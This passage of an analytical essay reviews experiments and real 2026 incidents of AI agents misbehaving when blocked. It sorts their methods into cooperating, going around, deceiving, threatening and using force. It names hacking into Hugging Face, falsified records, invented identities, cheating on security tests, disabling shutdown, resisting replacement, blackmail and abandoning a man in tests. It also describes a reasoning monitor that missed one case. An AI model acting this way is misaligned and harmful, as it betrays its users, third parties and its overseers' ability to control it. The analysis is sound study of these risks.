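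The testers had also switched off filters that normally block dangerous computer activity. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the safeguards on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

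Missing filters affect an agent's ability to do harm more than its choice of what to attempt. A filter that stops a forged email doesn't remove the agent's reason for writing it. Anthropic's models also still had their ordinary safety training, so its absence can't explain their choices. The incidents are therefore fairly good evidence that current models will sometimes choose such methods, though they are a poor guide to how often the public will encounter them.

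Nobody knows how often AI agents in general cheat when something blocks their task. AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in its security tests, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Such a list leaves out the agents that asked for help or gave up.

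### The five kinds of method

The break-ins count as going around an obstacle rather than as aggression against one. The attack on Hugging Face harmed the company, but Hugging Face was a third party on the route to the goal, not the obstacle itself.

| Kind of method | In experiments | In the real incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Opus 4 pleaded with decision-makers when it could | Agents pooled their work with other agents, but rarely with the people in charge |
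| Go around | Models disabled a shutdown program | Agents broke into Hugging Face and the organisations in Anthropic's cases |
| Deceive | Astra and Sol attacked imitation software projects | Agents falsified records and invented identities |
| Threaten | Models blackmailed an executive | None in the published accounts |
| Use force | Models cancelled a call for help and left a man to die | None in the published accounts |

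The last two rows don't show that agents avoid aggression when it is a real option, because most of these agents had nobody they could usefully threaten. A scoring program can't be blackmailed or injured. The exception is AISI's case, where the agent pressured the maintainer through invented colleagues, but AISI doesn't report that it threatened him with harm.

### What each forecaster would have expected

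Suppose that two people had made forecasts at the start of 2025. One reasoned from human employees, the other from instrumental convergence.

A forecaster who relied on human behavior would have predicted the cheating, because employees who face an unreachable target often falsify the figures, and students copy answers. She would also have predicted some blackmail, since people facing dismissal sometimes try it, but she would hardly have expected it from 96 employees in 100. Lynch and colleagues tested no humans, so the human rate in their scenario is unknown, and it would be higher if the employee had only the same two options.

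A forecaster who looked to office workers would probably have missed Mythos 5's false identities, because office workers seldom invent several people to wear down a stranger. Someone who studied human hackers could have predicted them. In an attack that came to light in 2024, an unknown person or group gained control of XZ Utils, a widely used piece of software, after apparently invented users had pressed its tired maintainer for help and faster updates. Mythos 5 may have read about this attack, though nobody has shown that it copied the idea.

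A forecaster reasoning from instrumental convergence would have correctly expected some agents to avoid shutdown and to gather access, passwords and computing power, whatever their task. He would also have been right that agents could do harm without anger or ambition, since AISI and Anthropic found that the agents were only trying to complete their tasks. But he could not have predicted whether an agent would plead, hack or forge. He would have had trouble explaining why Opus 4 resisted being replaced by a successor that shared its values, and more trouble explaining why some agents ruined their own tasks to help other agents. Those agents were making a mistake unless they cared about one another's scores, which he could not have predicted from the theory.

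People make sacrifices for colleagues, so the first forecaster might have allowed for some solidarity. But she would not have expected hundreds of strangers to divide up the work, appoint coordinators and attack a company within three days.

Both forecasters would probably have failed to predict that Mythos 5 would take the year on a computer's clock as proof that the internet was fake. People also interpret evidence in whatever way lets them carry on, so the bias is familiar. But few people have spent most of their working lives in simulations, so an employee looking for an excuse would not use this one.
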